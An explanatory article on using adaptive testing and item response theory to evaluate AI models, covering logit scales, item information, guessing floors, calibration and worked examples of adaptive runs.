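# Adaptive item selection in AI capability tests: why pass rates settle near one half and how to read them

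## What an adaptive test is and how it places questions and models on one scale

A computerized adaptive test is an exam in which software chooses each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. Psychologists developed the method for people, and researchers now also apply it to AI models, mainly large language models. Two models can each pass about half of their questions on the same adaptive test even if one is far more capable, because the stronger model is given hard questions and the weaker model easy ones. Reading their pass rates like ordinary exam marks would therefore wrongly suggest that the models are equally capable.

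### Fixed and adaptive tests

Most AI benchmarks are fixed tests, in which every model answers the same items. An item is one question or task that a model either passes or fails. The score is the raw pass rate, or passes divided by items given. The comparison is fair because the difficulty is the same for every model.

A fixed test is also wasteful, because a strong model passes nearly all the easy items and a weak one fails nearly all the hard ones, so the testers learn little from those answers. A test designer can't fix this by changing the mix of difficulties. Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compare two layouts. A "peaked" test, with most items near medium difficulty, measures average test-takers precisely, but for people more than one standard deviation from the average the scores are close to random error. A "rectangular" test spreads its items evenly from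 easy to hard and measures everyone about equally well, but less precisely than a peaked test measures people near the average.

An adaptive test in effect builds a separate peaked test around each test-taker. The software chooses from an item bank, a stock of items whose difficulties the testers have already estimated. It looks for matched items, those whose difficulty is close to its current estimate of the test-taker's ability. An adaptive run is one model's pass through such a test, from the first item to the last. Weiss and Şahin report that in many studies of human tests, adaptive testing cut the length by at least half without losing precision. In one extreme case, an average of 30 items from a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire gave scores that correlated at 0.93 with scores from the full set.

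Test-takers in an adaptive test may see different items, so their raw pass rates are not comparable. The testers need some other common measure.

### Ability, difficulty and the logit

Item response theory supplies that measure. It is a family of statistical models, worked out largely in the 1950s and 1960s, that give every test-taker a number called ability (written θ) and every item a number called difficulty (written b), both on the same line. The chance of a pass depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised, the probability P of passing is

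P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the gap is zero and P is one half. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test-taker passes it half the time.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |
| +2 | 88% |

The unit of the scale is the logit, short for "log-odds unit". The odds of passing are P divided by 1 − P, and the formula makes the natural logarithm of those odds equal to θ − b. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.72. *Computer-Adaptive Testing* (Linacre, 2000) gives the example of a test-taker with a 75 percent chance of passing an item. The odds are three to one, and the natural logarithm of three is about 1.1, so the person's ability is about 1.1 logits above the item's difficulty. The probability of passing depends only on this gap, so adding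 five to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, and testers can put the zero wherever is convenient.

Suppose the weaker of the two models from the opening has an ability of −1 and the stronger an ability of 2, so they are three logits apart whichever items they take. Each passes half of the items whose difficulty equals its ability. If they swapped items, the stronger model would pass 95 percent of the weaker one's set, and the weaker model would pass 5 percent of the stronger one's. On a fixed test whose items all have difficulty 0, the stronger would pass 88 percent and the weaker 27 percent.

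Linacre justifies placing exam questions on a scale of ability with an argument from the psychometrician David Andrich, who treats a written item as a stand-in for an examiner and each answer as a contest between the item and the test-taker. Chess ratings work in a similar way. A beginner who plays only equally rated beginners and a grandmaster who plays only equally rated grandmasters each win about half their games, counting a draw as half a win. Their ratings still differ, because a chess rating depends on the strength of the opponents as well as on the results. The arithmetic is also nearly the same. In the logistic version of the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one logit is worth about 174 points. However, both players' ratings change after a chess game, whereas in an adaptive run the item keeps its difficulty and only the estimate of the model's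 ability changes.

### Discrimination and guessing

Rasch's formula, also known as the one-parameter or 1PL model, has every item separating strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Real items differ. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination, a, for how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model one logit above an item's difficulty passes it 88 percent of the time if a is 2, but only 62 percent of the time if a is 0.5. If a is negative, stronger models fail the item more often than weaker ones, which usually points to a fault in the item. In *Position*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) urge AI evaluators to learn from human testing. They cite the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, where the item with the most negative discrimination contained an annotation error.

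Guessing calls for a third parameter. On a multiple-choice question with four options, even a hopeless model will be right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model (3PL) includes this guessing floor as c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c at 0.25, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty passes 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50. The formula reduces to the 2PL when c is zero, and to Rasch's when a is also one.

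Researchers disagree about which of the three to use. Linacre argues that adaptive testing nearly forces the use of Rasch's model, because discrimination and guessing show up in people's answers to items far from their level, and the software rarely gives them such items. Zhuang and colleagues use the 3PL. Linacre's argument is sound for exams that collect all their data adaptively, but it applies less to language models, because their evaluators often have full benchmark results in which each model answered every item, including many that were much too easy or too hard for it. The format of the items probably matters more, since guessing is a concern in multiple choice but only a minor one in programming tasks, where code has to run and pass its checks.

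### What the model assumes

All three formulas assume that the answers depend on a single ability. Linacre gives the example of a mathematics problem written in long-winded prose, which breaks this assumption. A wrong answer might mean poor arithmetic or poor reading, and a single score does not show which. He grants that no test is exactly one-dimensional and asks only for a useful approximation.

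Even as an approximation, a single ability scale can be doubtful for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) measured how closely agents' results on one task correlated with their results on another. The average correlation ranged from 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, to 0.03 on the web-navigation benchmark Mind2Web. Low correlations do not by themselves rule out a single ability, because one pass-or-fail attempt per task is a noisy measurement, but a correlation of 0.03 leaves very little for a common scale to capture. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software around the model that handles tools, memory and retries, so the ability being measured belongs to the model and scaffold together.

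The formulas also assume that answers are independent once ability is given. This means that if the testers knew a model's ability, a pass on one item would not change their forecast for the next. Ten questions about the same passage can break this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may fail all ten. A batch of items that leaked into the model's training data can also break it. In either case, the answers provide less evidence about ability than the formulas assume.

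Lastly, the software needs each item's difficulty before the run begins, along with its discrimination and guessing floor if the statistical model uses them. Without these values, it cannot pick a matched item or interpret the answer.

### Calibration

Testers estimate those numbers from the answers of earlier test-takers, a process called calibration. The data form a grid with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a pass or fail in each cell. A fitting program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed grid most probable. An item that only the strongest models passed gets a high difficulty. If every model passed an item, or every model failed it, the grid gives only an upper or lower limit on its difficulty, so the earlier test-takers need to vary in ability as well as be numerous.

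Having enough examinees is the harder requirement for AI. Weiss and Şahin caution that a programme with fewer than about 300 examinees may be unable to keep an item bank supplied with calibrated items. Ndzomga's eight agent benchmarks each had results from 13 to 101 agents, and the one with 13 agents had 307 tasks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of this situation, with few models, large banks and abilities that do not follow a bell curve, as a reason to check whether a fitting method can recover item parameters at all under such conditions.

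Question difficulties have to come from models reasonably like the ones under test. Difficulties from human exams would not work as a substitute because, as Zhuang and colleagues note, people and AI models find different things hard. Language models have solved intricate logical problems and then failed to tell whether 9.12 or 9.9 is larger.

### From oral examiners to the nursing exam

Adaptive testing is much older than computers. In *Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden traces it to oral examiners, who have always known that questions far too easy or too hard for a student are pointless, and who adjust the difficulty until they find the student's level. In the United States, written exams began to replace oral ones in the nineteenth century. At about that time, according to *Lessons From the Past*, a history of American educational testing, schools turned from serving elites to educating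 the masses.

Alfred Binet reintroduced adaptation in his intelligence tests of 1905. He ranked his questions by difficulty, started near his guess at the child's level, and moved to harder or easier groups of questions until he found where the child began to fail often. His method needed one examiner per child. Green explains in *The Promise of Tailored Tests* that this was impractical for large-scale testing, which relied on paper tests until interactive computers could take the examiner's place. Educational and military testers were experimenting with computerized versions by the early 1970s.

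The NCLEX, which nurses in the United States must pass to get a licence, is one of the best-known adaptive exams and has been adaptive since April 1994. The *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), from NCSBN, the council of nursing boards that runs the exam, says that each candidate answers between 85 and 150 items, and that the software picks each item so that the candidate has around a 50 percent chance of getting it right. As a result, *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT) Overview* (2012) explains, everyone answers about half the items correctly, but those who pass do so on harder items than those who fail. NCSBN decides who passes by comparing each candidate's ability estimate, rather than percent correct, with a passing standard, which is a fixed point on the same scale. It has since introduced partial credit for some items, so "half correct" is a less exact description than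 it was in 2012, but scoring is still based on estimated ability.

The council can do this because it has large pools of pretested items, which AI evaluators mostly lack. According to the 2012 overview, each pool held roughly 1,700 to 2,000 items, and hundreds of candidates had already answered each item as an unscored trial question. NCSBN (2011) also described continuous checks on whether candidates' answers fit the Rasch model.

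### Why evaluators of language models took it up

Cost was one reason. Zhuang and colleagues cite more than 4,000 hours of GPU time, or $10,000 in access fees, to run one language model through HELM, a broad suite of tests. Agents cost even more to test because each task can take many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project to compare agents on common benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks. One run of a leading model on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars and that a development cycle may involve dozens of runs.

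Fixed benchmarks can also stop separating the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of scores among the top five models on each of 60 language-model benchmarks with the expected measurement error. It rated saturation high or very high on 29 of them because the leaders' scores were so close together. Weaker models may still differ widely on the same tests, so evaluators lack a single test that separates models at every level. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU and MATH-500, the older benchmarks on which Indian models get their best results. Developers can have reasons other than saturation for leaving out a score, but without those scores, strong and weak models can't be compared on the same benchmarks.

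A shorter fixed test solves only part of this problem. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. But the result is a peaked test, which has the weakness Weiss and Şahin describe, because a new model far stronger than the earlier ones would pass nearly every remaining task. An adaptive test can keep easy and hard items in one bank, give each model only the items near its level, and still report all the models on a single scale. However, if the bank has no items hard enough for the strongest models, they will pass well over half of the items they get.

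## Why the most informative question is one the model passes about half the time

A good first question in twenty questions splits the possibilities roughly in half. "Is it alive?" is better than "Is it a giraffe?" because the player can already guess that the answer to the second is no, and that answer rules out only one animal. For the same reason, testers learn little when a strong model passes a very easy item.

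Suppose testers want to find out whether a model's ability is 0 or 1, and have no reason to favour either. Under Rasch's formula, the model would pass an item of difficulty −3 95 percent of the time if its ability were 0 and 98 percent of the time if it were 1. A pass therefore makes the higher ability only 1.03 times as likely as the lower one. A failure would make the lower ability 2.6 times as likely as the higher one, but the model fails such an item less than one time in twenty. On an item of difficulty 0.5, midway between the two abilities, the chances of passing are 38 and 62 percent, so either answer makes one ability 1.65 times as likely as the other. Failing the easy item is stronger evidence than either answer on the matched item, but it happens so rarely that the matched item gives, on average, seven to ten times as much evidence per answer, measured in log-odds.

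An item is informative when testers can't predict whether a model will pass it and the chance of passing changes with the model's ability. If an item asked for the result of a coin toss, every model would pass it half the time whatever its ability, and the testers would learn nothing.

### The information in one answer

Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, puts these two requirements into one number. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, one of the founding texts of item response theory, defined the information in a test score as the squared slope of the expected score divided by the score's variance. For a single item, scored one for a pass and zero for a failure, the expected score is the pass probability P and the variance is P(1 − P). This gives

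information = (slope of P)² / (P(1 − P))

The slope is the signal, or how fast the chance of passing rises with ability. The variance is the noise, or how much the answer varies by luck when ability stays the same. Under Rasch's model the slope happens to equal P(1 − P) as well, which one can check by differentiating his formula. One factor cancels, leaving

information = P(1 − P)

The information, P(1 − P), can be rewritten as 1/4 − (P − 1/2)². The squared term is never negative, so the information can't exceed one quarter, and it reaches one quarter only when P is one half.

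The most informative item also has the noisiest answer. Moving from an item that the model passes 90 percent of the time to one that it passes half the time raises the noise from 0.09 to 0.25, a factor of 2.8. But the slope rises by the same factor, and the formula squares the slope before dividing by the noise, so the information also grows 2.8-fold.

If a model's answers are independent given its ability, the information from each item adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate, the typical size of its error, is then roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Sixteen perfectly matched items give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5 logits. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 logits takes 100 such items, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 400.

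### What a mismatch costs

The relative efficiency of an item is P(1 − P) divided by its maximum, or 4P(1 − P). Its reciprocal is the factor by which a test has to grow to reach the same precision if all its items have pass probability P instead of one half. The last column below comes from Linacre (2006). *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* calculates how many items a test needs for a given standard error.

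| Chance of passing | Ability minus difficulty (logits) | Relative efficiency | Extra items needed | Items for a standard error of 0.3 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | none | 45 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.96 | 4% | 47 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 19% | 53 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.64 | 56% | 70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.36 | 178% | 124 |

An item the model has a 30 percent chance of passing is as informative as one it has a 70 percent chance of passing. The information curve is also quite flat near its top. An item whose difficulty is 0.4 logits from the model's ability loses only 4 percent of the information, and one a full logit away loses about 21 percent. Rough matching is therefore good enough, which helps evaluators of language models because their difficulty estimates often come from few earlier models. The losses become serious beyond about a logit and a half.

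The "half" in this result is one test-taker's chance of passing, which is easy to confuse with the share of a group that passes. If a fixed test is meant to pick out the top 10 percent of applicants, and guessing is not a concern, the right items are those that an applicant exactly on the dividing line passes half the time. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, about a quarter of all applicants will pass such an item. Lord (1953), in *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty*, described the common mistake of choosing items that 10 percent of applicants pass.

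### Sharp items can beat matched ones

When discriminations differ, as in the 2PL, the slope becomes aP(1 − P), and the same division gives

information = a²P(1 − P)

Each item still gives the most information about a model that passes it half the time, but that maximum is higher for items with higher discrimination. An item with a discrimination of 2 that the model passes 90 percent of the time gives 4 × 0.09, or 0.36, units of information. An item with a discrimination of 1 that the model passes half the time gives only 0.25. The more discriminating item is the better choice even though it is 1.1 logits too easy, and it remains better as long as the model's chance of passing it is between about 7 and 93 percent.

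van der Linden and Glas (2010), in *Elements of Adaptive Testing*, credit Birnbaum with the general result: unless guessing is possible, the ideal item has a difficulty equal to the test-taker's ability and the highest available discrimination. In a real bank the sharpest item is often not the best matched one, and the software has to trade one against the other.

In *Optimal Testing With Easy or Difficult Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Eggen and Verschoor (2004), of the Dutch testing institute Cito, simulated 40-item tests using a bank of 300 items with unequal discriminations. Choosing the most informative item at each step gave the same precision after 10 items as 30 randomly chosen ones. Choosing the item whose difficulty was nearest to the current ability estimate, which keeps the chance of passing each item close to 50 percent, took 22 items, more than twice as many. The average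 pass rate was close to one half under both rules (49.0 and 49.7 percent). Individual pass rates varied more under the first rule, with a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points against 8.5, because it often chose items that were somewhat too easy or too hard but had high discrimination.

Higher discrimination doesn't always help, though. A very steep curve is nearly flat away from the item's difficulty, so the item gives little information about a model whose ability is far from that difficulty. For a model one logit above the item's difficulty, the information is 0.20 when the discrimination is 1 and 0.42 when it is 2, but only 0.28 when it is 4. *Optimal item discrimination and maximum information* (1999) derives the best discrimination for each distance between ability and difficulty, taking guessing into account.

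Discriminations do differ widely in data from language models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, where a "pass" is the response that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. Within every benchmark, the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold, so peak information varied about a hundredfold. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, still favoured Rasch's simpler model on seven. The researchers attribute this to having only about 170 language models from which to estimate hundreds of additional parameters.

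These differences also change which items count as informative. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models on a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each language, they selected the more informative half of the items, once with the Rasch formula and once with the 2PL formula. The two selections typically shared about 57 percent of their items, compared with the 50 percent expected from two random halves.

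The highest fitted discriminations can be too high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two groups, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one group, and fitted the same items again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28 percent of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised the figure to 68 percent. Software that always picks the item with the highest calculated information will tend to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated, and the estimated standard error will then be too small.

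### Guessing raises the best pass rate

Unequal discrimination spreads pass rates around one half, but guessing raises the target pass rate, because a lucky pass looks just like a real one. In Birnbaum's simple picture, a test-taker either knows the answer, with a probability F given by the ordinary curve, or guesses and is right with probability c. On a matched four-option item, the model knows the answer half the time and guesses correctly another 12.5 percent of the time, so one pass in five is luck. On a harder item where it knows the answer only 20 percent of the time, it guesses correctly another 20 percent of the time, so half its passes are luck. The best item should therefore be a little easier than a matched one.

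To find out how much easier, start from P = c + (1 − c)F. The slope of P is (1 − c)aF(1 − F). Replacing F with (P − c) / (1 − c) and dividing the squared slope by P(1 − P) gives

information = a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P)

As P varies, this is largest where the derivative of its logarithm is zero:

2/(P − c) − 1/(1 − P) − 1/P = 0

The last two terms combine to 1 / (P(1 − P)), so the condition becomes 2P(1 − P) = P − c, or 2P² − P − c = 0. The positive solution is Birnbaum's result for guessing:

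P = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4

With no guessing, c is zero and the formula gives one half. The table shows other cases, assuming that a guess is equally likely to be any of the options. The last column compares the item's maximum information with that of an equally discriminating item that can't be guessed.

| Answer format | Guessing floor | Chance of passing a matched item | Best chance of passing | Highest information |
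|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ten options | 0.10 | 55% | 59% | 82% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 62.5% | 68% | 62% |
| Two options | 0.50 | 75% | 81% | 36% |

Most of the increase in the pass rate comes from lucky guesses, and only a small part from using easier items. With a discrimination of 1, the best four-option item is just 0.31 logits easier than the model's ability, and an item whose difficulty equals that ability gives 97 percent as much information. Guessing has a larger effect on test length, as the last column shows. Even with the best choice of items, a test made of two-option questions needs about 2.8 times as many questions as a test with open answers, and a four-option test needs about 1.6 times as many.

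A pass rate of one half therefore means different things in different formats. On open-answer items, it is what you get when the items' difficulty matches the model's ability. On four-option items, it means that the model knows about a third of the answers and that the items are about 0.7 logits too hard for it. On two-option items, a model that passes half does no better than guessing, so its answers show only that its ability is very low relative to the items.

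### Do language models show a guessing floor?

The formula needs a value for c, and the number of options gives only a first estimate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that the fitted floor is often below the chance rate, which makes "pseudo-chance level" a better name for it than "guessing parameter". A well-written wrong option can attract weak test-takers, who then do worse than if they had chosen at random.

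Studies of language models differ on whether the floor is worth including, and much of the disagreement seems to come from the kind of items they used. Dhar and colleagues compared the three models on the mathematics problems, which have open answers, and on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 3PL fitted best on most of their 53 combinations of benchmark, language and subject. But adding the floor hardly changed which mathematics problems the formula rated as most informative, while it noticeably changed the selection of multiple-choice questions. They suggest that successful guesses are almost nonexistent on the mathematics problems but common enough to matter on the multiple-choice questions.

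Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found little use for a floor. Adding one improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks by AIC, the more lenient of two criteria, and on none by BIC. The exception was HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers think the judge may have been lenient on some of its items, which would let even a weak model pass now and then. The models in the study wrote free-form responses, which a program or another language model judged, so there were no options to guess among. The result is therefore good evidence against adding a floor to tests of that kind, but little evidence about multiple-choice tests.

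Even when a floor appears in the data, it may not come from guessing. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimated a floor for every item in five benchmarks, using results from more than 3,000 models. They describe it as the chance that a weaker model answers correctly for unintended reasons. One such reason would be that the model saw the question in training, which could affect open-answer items too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) instead fixes the floor at one divided by the number of options. This avoids having to estimate the floor, which is hard with few models, but it means assuming that there are no tempting wrong options or leaked answers.

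For multiple-choice tests of language models, it seems safest to expect the most informative pass rate to be well above one half, and to calculate it from the floors in the item bank rather than from the number of options alone. For programming tasks and other open-answer items, one half is still a reasonable expectation unless the scoring is lenient.

### Tests made easier on purpose

Some adaptive tests for people aim for a pass rate above one half even when nobody can guess the answers. Eggen and Verschoor give two reasons. A test on which everyone fails half the items can feel very hard, which may increase anxiety and lower performance. Also, the average pupil traditionally answers 60 or 70 percent of the questions on a school test correctly. Alternatively, test-takers can choose the difficulty of each item. Eggen and Verschoor cite a review that found less anxiety and slightly higher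 scores when they do, but such tests take longer and need more items for the same precision.

One study measured how many more items a test needs when the software chooses easier ones. It simulated 4,000 test-takers with normally distributed abilities, each of whom answered 40 items, and varied the target pass rate from 10 to 90 percent. For each target, it calculated how many items gave the same precision as 30 items drawn at random from the same bank.

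With a 300-item Rasch bank, the software picked the item whose predicted pass rate was closest to the target. This method failed when items differed in discrimination, because it didn't account for how much information each item carried. Eggen and Verschoor therefore devised another method, in which the software lowers the current ability estimate and picks the item that is most informative at that lower ability. For a 70 percent target, it lowers the estimate by 0.85 logits divided by the item's discrimination. The right-hand columns below show results for this method on a bank of 3,000 items with three levels of discrimination.

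| Target pass rate | Rasch bank, 300 items: actual pass rate | Rasch bank: items needed | Large bank, 3,000 items: actual pass rate | Large bank: items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 22 | 50% | 11 |
| 60% | 58% | 23 | 60% | 12 |
| 70% | 65% | 25 | 70% | 13 |
| 80% | 71% | 30 | 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 75% | 37 | 89% | 29 |

In the Rasch bank, an 80 percent target eliminated the benefit of adaptive testing, and a 90 percent target was worse than drawing items at random. Actual pass rates also fell well short of the higher targets, because the bank had too few very easy items for the weaker test-takers. The large bank had enough easy items, and the number of items it needed was close to the theoretical number. Raising the target from 50 to 70 percent increased the test from 11 items to 13, an 18 percent increase where the formula predicts 19. An 80 percent target needed 55 percent more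 items than a 50 percent target, where the formula predicts 56.

Eggen and Verschoor underestimate how many extra items a test needs to reach a 70 percent pass rate. They conclude that targets of 60 or 70 percent are practical, and say that with a 300-item bank whose items differ in discrimination, a 70 percent pass rate requires only about one additional item. But the simulated test-takers in that condition actually passed 61 percent of items. When the researchers kept the 70 percent target but also limited how often the software could use any one item, as many exams do to keep their questions secret, the pass rate was only 55.5 percent, not far from one half.

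Test anxiety and school tradition are reasons to accept the extra items that an easier test for people needs, but neither applies in any obvious way to language models. An evaluator who pays for every answer would normally choose the most informative items. With multiple-choice items, though, a fairly easy test needs few extra items. Eggen and Verschoor noted that the symmetry between easy and hard tests would disappear once the statistical model included guessing, but left that case to later work. Under the formula for guessing, a test of four-option items needs the fewest items at a 68 percent pass rate. It needs about 15 percent more at 80 percent and about 39 percent more at 50 percent.

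## How an adaptive run proceeds, from first question to stopping

Picking an item that a model has an even chance of passing requires knowing the model's ability, which is what the testers want to find out. An adaptive run therefore starts from a guess at that ability and corrects it as the answers come in.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Anything the testers already know about the model | A first ability estimate |
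| Choose an item | The current estimate and the unused items in the bank | One item |
| Answer | The item | A pass or a fail |
| Update | The answers so far and the difficulties of those items | A new estimate and its standard error |
| Check | The standard error and the number of items given | Another round, or the final estimate |

Some tests give several items before each update. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model benchmarks, notes that sequential rounds take more wall-clock time. A fixed benchmark can send a model thousands of items at once, while a strictly adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next one. Batches are a sensible compromise when time matters more than the number of items.

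### Two runs worked by hand

The simplest version of the loop needs only arithmetic. It uses a method that the statisticians Robbins and Monro published in 1951 for finding the input at which an uncertain process gives a chosen average result. Lord (1969), in *Robbins-Munro Procedures for Tailored Testing*, evaluated it as a way of choosing test items. If the target is a pass rate of one half, the rule is

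next difficulty = current difficulty + step × (result − 1/2)

where the result is one for a pass and zero for a fail. Joseph (2015), in *Efficient Robbins-Monro Procedure for Binary Data*, gives the two conditions on the steps. They must add up to infinity, so that the search can reach any ability however far away it starts, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the luck of individual answers eventually averages out. Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of the item, meet both conditions. The most efficient choice in a long run is 1/(t × slope), where the slope is how fast the chance of passing changes near the target. For a matched Rasch item the slope is one quarter, so the step is 4/t. Half of that is 2/t, so the difficulty goes up by 2/t logits after a pass and down by 2/t after a fail.

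The table shows two models that both start at difficulty 0. Model A passes its first item, so its next item is 2 logits harder. It fails that one, so the following item is 1 logit easier. Model B fails its first item and passes its second, so its difficulty falls by 2 logits and then rises by 1.

| Item | Size of move after it | Model A: difficulty | Model A: answer | Model B: difficulty | Model B: answer |
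|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | pass | 0.00 | fail |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | fail | −2.00 | pass |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | pass | −1.00 | fail |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.67 | pass | −1.67 | pass |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.17 | fail | −1.17 | pass |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.77 | pass | −0.77 | fail |
| 7 | 0.29 | 2.10 | fail | −1.10 | pass |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.81 | pass | −0.81 | fail |
| 9 | 0.22 | 2.06 | fail | −1.06 | pass |
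| 10 | 0.20 | 1.84 | fail | −0.84 | fail |
| Final estimate | | **1.64** | | **−1.04** | |

Each model passes 5 of its 10 items, yet their ability estimates differ by 2.7 logits. If those estimates are right, model B would pass about 6 percent of items whose difficulty matches model A's ability.

A little algebra shows why this rule drives the pass rate towards one half. Write D₁, D₂ and so on for the difficulties. The rule makes t × Dₜ₊₁ equal to t × Dₜ plus 2 after a pass, or minus 2 after a fail. Adding up these equations for all n items, most terms cancel, which leaves

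next difficulty = average difficulty so far + 4 × (pass rate − 1/2)

As the moves shrink and the difficulty settles, the next item's difficulty gets closer to the average difficulty, so the pass rate must approach one half regardless of the model's ability. Models A and B passed exactly half their items, so each one's final estimate is the average difficulty of its ten items.

*Practical adaptive testing* (Wright, 1988) gives a short procedure that uses the same moves of 2/t. An item bank may have no item at exactly the target difficulty, so the procedure uses the nearest one and calculates the next move from that item's actual difficulty. At the end, it estimates ability as the average item difficulty plus the natural logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. With five passes and five failures, the logarithm is zero, and the ability estimates are again 1.64 and −1.04, with a standard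 error of 0.63.

The rule does not adjust for discrimination. An item with discrimination a has a slope of a/4 at its difficulty, so the best move is 2/(at), and on items with a discrimination of 0.5 the standard moves are half the size they should be. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, reports that a first step of twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25 percent, while a first step of half the best size reduces it by close to 100 percent. He therefore advises experimenters to start with larger steps when in doubt.

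### Estimating ability from the whole record

Most adaptive tests re-estimate ability from all the answers after each item. A maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. For each candidate ability, the software multiplies the model's chances of passing each item it passed and failing each item it failed, then picks the ability with the largest product. Under Rasch's formula, this is the ability at which the expected number of passes on those items equals the actual number.

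At an ability of 1.64, the expected number of passes on model A's ten items is 4.93. At 1.67 it is 5.00, so 1.67 is model A's likelihood estimate. Model B's estimate is −1.04, the same as before. The standard errors are 0.66 logits for model A and 0.65 for model B. A test that used likelihood estimates throughout would have chosen slightly different items. For example, the likelihood estimate after model A's first three answers is 1.80, so the fourth item would have been a little harder than the one in the table.

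When items differ in discrimination, the likelihood method gives more weight to answers on the more discriminating items. It cannot give a finite ability estimate until the model has passed at least one item and failed at least one. After a single pass, for example, the estimate has no upper limit, because a higher ability always makes the pass more probable. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, make the items harder until the first failure, or easier until the first pass. Halkitis (1993), in *Computer-adaptive Testing Algorithm*, describes a working test for nursing students that starts each record with one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure on items of average difficulty, and drops them later.

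Bayesian methods avoid the problem by starting with a prior, a distribution of abilities that the testers consider plausible before seeing any answers. The software combines the prior with the likelihood and usually reports the mean of the resulting distribution, called the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 logit, one pass on an item of difficulty 0 raises the EAP estimate to 0.41, whereas the hand rule raises it to 2.

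That caution biases estimates toward the middle of the prior. With the same prior, the ten-answer records above give estimates of about 1.1 for model A and −0.7 for model B, so the gap shrinks from 2.7 logits to less than 2. The prior contributes about as much information as four matched items, which matters a good deal in a run of ten but very little in a run of 200. Han and Huh, in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, say that test developers often prefer maximum likelihood because it avoids this bias, and that some tests use EAP for the early items and maximum likelihood for the final estimate. That combination seems good for AI models too, because a new model may be much stronger than the ones that shaped the prior, and a Bayesian estimate from a short run would then understate its ability.

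### Choosing the next item

After updating the ability estimate, the software can pick the item whose difficulty is closest to it or the item that provides the most information. When discriminations differ, the information rule tends to select the most discriminating items first, while the estimate may still be off by a logit or more. The software can therefore waste these items on difficulties far from the model's true ability. Chang and Ying recommend starting with less discriminating items and saving the most discriminating ones for later. They also construct an extreme case in which the discriminations keep growing and the estimate can stay below the true ability permanently, because each answer on a highly discriminating item moves it so little. Discriminations don't keep growing in any real item bank, but the case illustrates why the order matters.

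The information rule also uses a bank unevenly. Han and Huh simulated 2,000 test-takers who each answered 20 items from a bank of 400. The rule left at least half of the items unused and used some of the sharpest ones too often. A common remedy is to choose at random among the best few items. In the simulation, this reduced the heaviest use only slightly, but with little loss of precision. Exam boards do it mainly to stop questions from leaking. Li and colleagues draw at random from the five most informative items when testing language models, to avoid relying too much on particular types of item. A second run on the same model will then probably use different items, so evaluators need to save the random seed to reproduce a run exactly.

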